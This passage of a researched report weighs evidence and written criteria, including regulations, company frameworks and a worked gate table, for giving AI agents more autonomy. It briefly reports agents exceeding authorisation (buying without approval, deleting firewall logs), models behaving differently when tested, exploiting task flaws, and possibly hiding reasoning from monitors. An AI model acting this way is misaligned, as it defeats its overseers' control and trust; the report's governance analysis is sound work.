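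Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who have stopped approving actions have few ways to object except interrupting, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. People who had bad experiences with automatic approval may also have left before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that Claude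 Code requires approval by default, so new users start with more supervision.

The API data cover a wider range of work. About 80% of actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these judgements from the context of each action. Anthropic's staff checked a sample and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats the supervision figures as upper limits. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

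People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. They therefore supervised a smaller share of the work where, according to the interviewed teams, errors are more common. Much of the difference is probably because approving each step becomes tedious on a long task.

The low share of irreversible actions is encouraging, but deleting a live database counts the same as sending a reminder. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and programmers can undo most changes to code. A company whose agent mostly sends messages or moves money would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

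### Whether users hold agents back

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that the longest turns grew steadily, whereas they would be expected to jump with each new model if better models were the only cause. It also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

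METR's five hours is the time a human would need for the work, and Anthropic's 42 minutes is the time the agent took, a difference Anthropic acknowledges. The two figures therefore don't show that users give agents less work than the agents can handle. An agent that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would already be working at METR's limit. Agents fail half the time at that limit, so users who give them less work may want better odds of success.

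Running time is a poor measure of success. An agent that spends 45 minutes pursuing a wrong approach counts the same as one that spends 45 minutes fixing a difficult fault. When Anthropic examined why people interrupted Claude, 17% of the cases involved it being slow, getting stuck or doing too much, so users saw some long turns as failures. The steady growth in running time may well show that people increasingly trusted the agent, but people can trust an agent more than its work justifies.

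Anthropic's best evidence comes from its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This evidence at least includes a measure of success, but Claude judged both which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded. The doubled rate could still be low, for example if it rose from 20% to 40%. Anthropic's staff also know the product unusually well.

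Anthropic earns more when customers give Claude more work, so it has an interest in concluding that they give Claude too little. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and Anthropic discusses the weaknesses of its data at length. But a firm deciding whether to loosen its controls would need the agent's error rate, preferably measured by someone who doesn't sell the agent.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier judged whether each user had achieved their aim, and counted a success as verified only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code.

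| User's apparent expertise in the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or above | 28–33% | 91–92% |

For an intermediate user, the failure rate could therefore be about 8% or about 70%, depending on the definition. Neither figure would be much use in a deployment gate, because a session without firm evidence of success may have gone well, and code can pass its tests and still be wrong. The measure also depends partly on whether users confirm success. Managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to tell the agent when it has done what they asked.

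Anthropic says it can't observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code afterwards. It also excluded sessions with no person involved, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity. Those sessions are the closest to autonomous use, so the best available success rates omit cases where nobody is there to correct the agent.

### The case against approving every action

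Anthropic concludes from its data that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene.

Each prompt in a Claude Code session sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Someone who has to approve every action will probably stop reading them, much as the physicians in the messaging experiment sent faulty drafts unedited. OpenAI's experience with its long-horizon model also showed that a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

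But Anthropic's alternative works only if users watch the agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found that they rarely did. Most looked at an agent's reasoning only when they had a reason to. They noticed problems from rough cues, such as a task taking unusually long. If a developer stops an agent for that reason, Anthropic's statistics count an interruption even though the developer wasn't following the work.

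The developers put more effort into preparation and later review. They broke large jobs into small pieces they could test separately, which may be one reason they saw little need to watch the agents work. One developer read every line of code written for important software, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Some took shortcuts in review, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct or assuming that the agent had followed its stated plan.

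Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed only 17 people in July and August 2025, shortly before the period Anthropic studied. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The results show that interruptions are weak evidence of active monitoring, though they don't refute Anthropic's interpretation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch an agent's errors, and that people need to supervise the agent while it works. If so, even these experienced developers relied mostly on reviewing outputs, the weaker check.

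Intervening also cannot undo an email that the agent has already sent. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt users far less often than requiring it for every action. By Anthropic's figures, 0.8% of actions are irreversible, so a user would see one request in every 125 actions, or roughly one in every 12 prompts. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from the API and from Claude Code. The rule would also need software that recognises an irreversible action before it happens. Still, Anthropic's argument against requiring approval for every action is much stronger than any argument against requiring it for irreversible ones.

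### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how a company uses agents when it has early access to the best models and staff who know how to direct them. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

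In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded on a hypothetical 80% of such tasks, they would have succeeded without help on fewer than 40%. A company that removed the researcher because of the 80% success rate would see far fewer successes than it expected.

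A researcher may intervene because the agent made a mistake, because she changed her mind, or because she forgot to mention a detail. A task without interventions may still contain an error that she missed. OpenAI used an agent to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Excluding them could raise or lower the measured success rate, and they may also be the tasks that are hardest for a person to check.

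By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for each workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Agents can run in parallel, and their hours count whether or not anyone uses the result. OpenAI's researchers were also asking human support teams fewer questions, which suggests they found the agents' answers useful, or at least quicker to get.

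When OpenAI introduced its agents to research, people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents produced. Research is among the most open-ended kinds of work, but the company has given agents the better-defined parts and kept the most open-ended part for people.

### How far other companies have gone

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, carried out in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

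Most of this use was still limited in scope. No more than 12% of all respondents reported using agents at scale in any single business function. The rate was highest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which mainly serve a company's own employees. Teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* also often started with internal users. The pattern may also reflect where agents save the most money, since companies have reasons other than caution to start with software.

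AI use had grown, but the share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI was 37%, about the same as the year before. This was despite 80% saying AI had made them more productive. Unreliable output may be one reason, because people have to find and fix the mistakes. Companies may also need time to reorganise their work. The survey doesn't show how much either contributed.

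Tinkoff and colleagues rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Even if every answer is accurate, the number of companies scaling agents is poor evidence that agents are ready. Companies copy their competitors, and one that started scaling in January may not yet have seen a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases.

### Errors that nobody recorded

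Logs and surveys both miss some errors, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. If a wrong answer passes the tests and the user accepts it, the log looks the same as it would for a correct answer. Survey respondents can't report errors they never noticed.

Counting the errors that staff correct can make a dangerous deployment look as good as a safe one. Suppose two retailers each have an assistant that drafts 10,000 replies a month, and both retailers count the errors their staff correct.

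| | Careful reviewers | Hurried reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% | 6% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 30% |
| Errors that staff correct | 180 | 180 |
| Errors that reach customers | 20 | 420 |

Both retailers would report that staff corrected 1.8% of replies, but the second would send out 21 times as many mistakes. If the second retailer's reviewers rushed even more, its recorded error rate would fall and its assistant would seem to improve. The drop in interventions at Anthropic could in principle have a similar cause, though the rising success rate suggests that better models explain at least some of it.

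A deployment gate has to measure the errors that get through and the harm they cause. *READY or Not* recommends judging the agent and its reviewers together, by whether they reach the reliability that the work requires and how much review that takes. In its tests, agents with similar success rates on their own could support quite different combinations of reliability and human review. Neither an agent's solo score nor the number of actions that users approve would have shown this difference.

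The two retailers could find out which of them has the problem by each rechecking a random sample of the replies their staff approved. In a sample of 299, the second retailer should find about 13 errors and the first most likely none or one. The person rechecking needs the order records and enough time to read them, or she will miss the same errors as the original reviewers. She should also record what each error cost.

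## Written criteria for widening a deployment

A recheck of approved replies shows the retailer how many errors reach its customers. Someone still has to decide how low that number must be for the next stage, preferably in writing and before anyone has seen the result. Governments and AI companies have published criteria for such decisions. Most describe the evidence to collect and leave the acceptable failure rate to the organisation deploying the system.

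### Phases under a ceiling

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, from five countries in total, published guidance on agents. In their phased approach, a firm evaluates the agent continuously and uses the results to decide when to widen its scope or withdraw autonomy. The agencies also want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that makes this decision itself may act without asking, as Operator did when it bought eggs without approval.

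In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company lets an agent write to any file on its devices so it can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting the logs. Even a long record of successful patches would not have justified permission to delete logs, so the criteria for widening a deployment have to cover permissions as well as tasks.

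The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would leave little to add in the later phases. But the agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and the agreement of several agents as well for high-stakes ones, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work.

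The most plausible reading is that the phases are limited to low-risk tasks until "security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature". Until then, a firm can add more of these tasks or supervise the same ones less closely. But the agencies classify actions by the likelihood of harm as well as its impact and reversibility, so a firm could call a task low-risk because its agent rarely fails at it. If one failure would be very expensive, the firm would need tens of thousands of cases without a failure to support that claim.

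The agencies set no numerical threshold, perhaps deliberately, since they think gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". The Princeton group also set none when it recommended minimum levels of consistency and safety. Utah's rule about the first 250 renewals is a rare exception. Even without a written threshold, a firm that widens an agent's access after 50 clean cases has in effect accepted a failure rate of up to about 6%.

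### Rules for high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for particular uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Before releasing a system for one of these high-risk uses, the provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also manage risks throughout the system's life and design it so that people can oversee it. The testing requirement is close to a written criterion for widening a deployment, although the provider chooses the threshold.

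These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment by a person, unless they profile people. That gives companies a legal reason to start with narrow tasks. A company can lose the exemption by widening the task, even if the model stays the same.

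The US Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21 calls an AI use high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. A use can qualify even if a person oversees the decision, which is sensible given how many planted errors physicians missed.

For high-impact uses, agencies must meet seven minimum requirements:

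- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment
- continued monitoring
- training for operators
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and appeals for people affected
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

The impact assessment must compare the AI's expected benefit with that of existing processes. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it.

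OMB's closest equivalent to a criterion for widening a deployment is its rule on "significant modification", which includes a significant change in a system's scope or purpose. An agency must plan to reassess the system after such a change. If an agency moved an assistant from explaining a benefit to deciding who receives it, the evidence from the first task would no longer be enough.

Small pilots are exempt from the minimum requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks them, but the agency must still apply the requirements where practicable. OMB doesn't say how many people a pilot may include or how many months it may last, so a careless agency could do a good deal of harm during a pilot.

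*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) describes memos from both the Biden and Trump administrations that set minimum practices U.S. agencies must have in place before they use AI. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB added requirements for contracts to buy language models and told agencies to let staff report outputs that violate the memo's principles.

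### When nobody has declared the use

Rules about uses work best when someone can name the use in advance. A program that scores loan applications has one purpose, while a general assistant can take on a new one with every message. For example, a customer might ask the retailer's assistant whether she can pay in instalments, and the assistant might ask about her income and turn her down. The retailer may then be assessing credit, one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, even though nobody at the company decided to.

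The same problem can arise inside a government office. An official might ask a general chatbot to summarise a disability claim, read the summary and reject the claim. Under OMB's definition, the use is high-impact if the summary was a principal basis for her decision, which depends on how carefully she read the rest of the file. A list of the software her agency has bought would not show whether the use was high-impact.

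Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the model's developer doesn't know all its uses and the organisation deploying it doesn't know how it was built. OMB allows agencies without direct access to a model to test it by sending it queries. Under the AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. This rule is reasonable when the company chooses the new use, but harder to apply when a customer introduces that use halfway through a conversation.

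The retailer can reduce the problem with ordinary software that stops the assistant from approving or refusing credit and passes such requests to staff. But the assistant could still give bad advice about credit, so the retailer also needs to test it on subjects it is supposed to avoid.

Regulators could instead set rules based on what a model can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on behalf of OpenAI for mandatory "capability-based" national regulation. Such rules can apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model. But a model too weak to help build a weapon can still cause harm in ordinary use, for example by sending a refund to the wrong person.

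### Dangerous capability and reliable performance

Most company safety frameworks concern severe harm from a model's abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and traces the first to a pilot in September 2023. Companies typically plan to evaluate their models during training and both before and after deployment.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model with a High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical.

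A risk qualifies for tracking under the framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. An assistant's ordinary refund errors don't qualify, however common, because they are neither severe nor new. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also about catastrophic and systemic risks.

Progress has opposite effects at the two kinds of gate. A model may need fewer checks as it gets better at calculating refunds, but it needs stronger safeguards as it gets better at finding security flaws. A single upgrade can improve both skills, so a developer should not treat passing one gate as evidence that the model will pass the other.

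OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra spans both categories, because a model that exceeds its authorisation is unreliable on ordinary tasks and more dangerous if it also has strong cyber-security skills. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

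OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader set of checks. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it from isolated research environments to employee use, and again before public release. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During research, when OpenAI knows least about the model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access.

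| Criteria | What brings them into play | What the organisation must show | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance | More access or autonomy for an agent | Good results from continuous evaluation | Reliable performance and security |
| EU AI Act | A high-risk use | Results that meet thresholds set in advance | Reliable performance |
| OMB memorandum | A significant effect on rights or safety | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Reliable performance |
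| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A High or Critical capability | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Dangerous capability |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A move to internal or public use | Sufficient protections for the model's abilities and access | Both |

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on capability thresholds and show sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Like OpenAI's old length caps, perplexity is a proxy. It may track general ability fairly well, but it can't show whether an agent will stay within its permissions, so the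 proposal would combine it with other evaluations.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer starts with a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have used such arguments.

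The retailer might claim that its assistant can safely issue refunds of up to $50. To support this, it would have to show that the assistant rarely approves a wrong refund, that the payment software blocks larger refunds, and that staff would notice if errors became more common. It would also have to show that its evidence came from the version of the assistant it plans to use. If the payment limit turned out to be flawed, everyone could see which part of the argument had failed, which they couldn't tell from a single overall test score.

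OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, the day news broke that GPT-6.1 Astra had been cancelled. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

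The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that some of OpenAI's guidelines concern training itself. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and should track whether models recognise tests, with limits that would block a run. They should also keep records that an agent cannot alter.

Other guidelines concern who can stop a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any one of them could veto the run. However, all of them would still work for a company that wants the model finished. The article also reports that the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

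The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. A customer could not use them to decide which tasks to delegate, but could apply the same method.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part of the work resembles a safety case. It will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, by testing four claims:

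- Training did not give the models an incentive to do so.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not provoke it.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about monitors, because a clean record of internal use would be much weaker evidence if the model could hide its reasoning. A safety case makes this dependence easier to see.

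In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

A safety case can also leave out the most important danger. The retailer's argument about refunds doesn't cover customers who discover a phrase that makes the assistant approve every request. Reviewers would need to look for missing claims as well as weak evidence.

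### An illustrative gate table

The table below is an example of how the retailer could write its gates. Its thresholds come from the invented costs used earlier, not from any published standard. A serious error is one that costs about $1,000.

| Stage | Permissions | Evidence required | Minimum clean cases | Human checks | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts replies | Read policies and the current customer's account | Drafts for old messages; reviewers tested with planted errors | 59 drafts with no serious error; 29 planted errors, all caught | Staff approve every reply | Reviewers miss six of 29 new planted errors |
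| 2. Sends routine replies | Also send replies to listed questions | Stage 1 drafts on those questions, checked by a second person | 1,497 replies with no error | Staff approve other replies and audit 299 sent replies a month | An audit finds three errors |
| 3. Issues small refunds | Also pay up to $50 per refund, within a daily total | Proposed refunds compared with staff decisions | 1,497 approvals with no wrong payment | Staff decide refusals and larger refunds | Refunds reach the daily total |
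| 4. Answers any request | Also reply on any subject, still with access to one account at a time | Drafts on the full mix of requests; attempts to break the limits | 29,956 conversations with no serious error | Staff approve larger refunds, deletions and account closures | The assistant tries to exceed its permissions or misreports an action |

The numbers in the last three stages are set to keep the expected loss per case similar. In the earlier example, errors that got past careful reviewers cost the retailer about 11 cents per reply. After 1,497 clean replies, the retailer can claim a failure rate below 0.2%. If the average error still costs $54.75, that rate limits the expected loss to about 11 cents per reply. A wrong refund costs at most $50, so the same number of clean decisions limits the expected loss from wrong refunds to ten cents per decision. In stage 4, the much larger sample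 limits the expected loss from $1,000 errors to ten cents per conversation, though cheaper errors would add to it.

Stage 1 has a looser standard because staff read every draft. Fifty-nine drafts without a serious error are only enough to claim a serious-error rate below 5%, but if reviewers catch all 29 planted errors, the retailer can claim a catch rate of at least 90%.

The stage 2 audit allows for chance errors by triggering a step back only when a sample of 299 replies contains three or more errors. An assistant that gets 0.2% of replies wrong would reach that threshold only about 2% of the time. If its failure rate rose to 2%, it would reach the threshold about 94% of the time. A single serious error need not close the whole stage, but the retailer should return that type of question to staff until it finds the cause.

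Stage 4 is narrower than in the original plan, which gave the assistant full access to accounts and required no approval. The assistant is confined to one account because testing can't rule out a rare exposure of the customer database. Staff approve only the actions that could do the most damage, in line with Anthropic's objection to requiring approval for every action.

A new model also triggers a step back at any stage. The retailer needs to act quickly on all its triggers. Its payment software can enforce the daily refund total immediately, but an email to a manager may go unread all weekend. In September, OpenAI's training run continued for hours after an alert. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a control that can stop research models' output within 35 seconds of a command.

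### Whether fixed thresholds invite gaming

When a product must reach a certain score to launch, its team has a reason to raise the score without improving the product. The retailer's team could choose easy messages for the test, or repeat it until the assistant passed by luck. OMB encourages agencies to check that vendors have not trained a system on the test data, because the system would then do better in the test than in use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents themselves can behave differently during an evaluation.

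The retailer can make the test harder to game by freezing the assistant's version before drawing cases at random from new messages. Someone outside the product team should grade them, and the report should include every failed attempt. Monthly audits also matter because an assistant that passed by luck will probably make errors more often in use than in the test.

Without a fixed threshold, a manager who saw five errors in 1,497 replies could decide that this was close enough. A good compromise is to let reviewers reject an assistant that meets the threshold but not approve one that misses it. They could then reject an assistant for a kind of failure that nobody had thought to count.

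Some exceptions may still be necessary. OMB lets an agency waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency has to justify the waiver in writing, renew it every year and generally publish a summary. The retailer could adopt a similar rule that requires a manager who launches early to sign a written explanation.

### What it costs to wait

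When the criteria delay a wider deployment, customers wait longer for answers, staff keep checking work that may not need it, and the developer learns less about real use. After its experience with the long-horizon model, OpenAI concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

But OpenAI learned this from a small, monitored group, so the example supports early use under tight limits much better than it supports a fast public launch. OMB's exemption for pilots rests on the same reasoning. The retailer can also learn from real requests by running the assistant in shadow mode before each step.

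How long a gate takes depends on how common the task is. Suppose each human check costs $1.50 and half of the retailer's 10,000 monthly messages are routine. Staff could check 1,497 routine replies in about nine days for roughly $2,250, less than the $7,500 a month the retailer spends checking every routine reply. If only one message in 20 asks for a small refund, collecting the same number of refund cases takes three months. The stage 4 gate also takes three months and costs about $45,000.

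The gate is clearly worth having for routine replies. The case for stage 4 is weaker, and the retailer might do better to keep adding well-tested kinds of request to its list and leave the rest to staff.

The retailer should also compare the assistant with its existing service. If employees get 1% of small refunds wrong, requiring an error rate of 0.2% from the assistant could keep a better system out of use. The retailer has some reason to be stricter with software, because it can repeat one mistake across thousands of customers before anyone notices. But the daily cap on total refunds limits that danger, so the retailer could reasonably accept a higher failure rate for refunds than for replies that have no such limit.

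Waiting can put a company behind its competitors. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let companies be cautious without falling behind. Mowshowitz thought shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a modest loss because new models were arriving so quickly, and OpenAI released a successor about seven weeks later. A retailer whose assistant narrowly fails a gate may likewise lose only a few weeks waiting for the next model, plus the time to test it.
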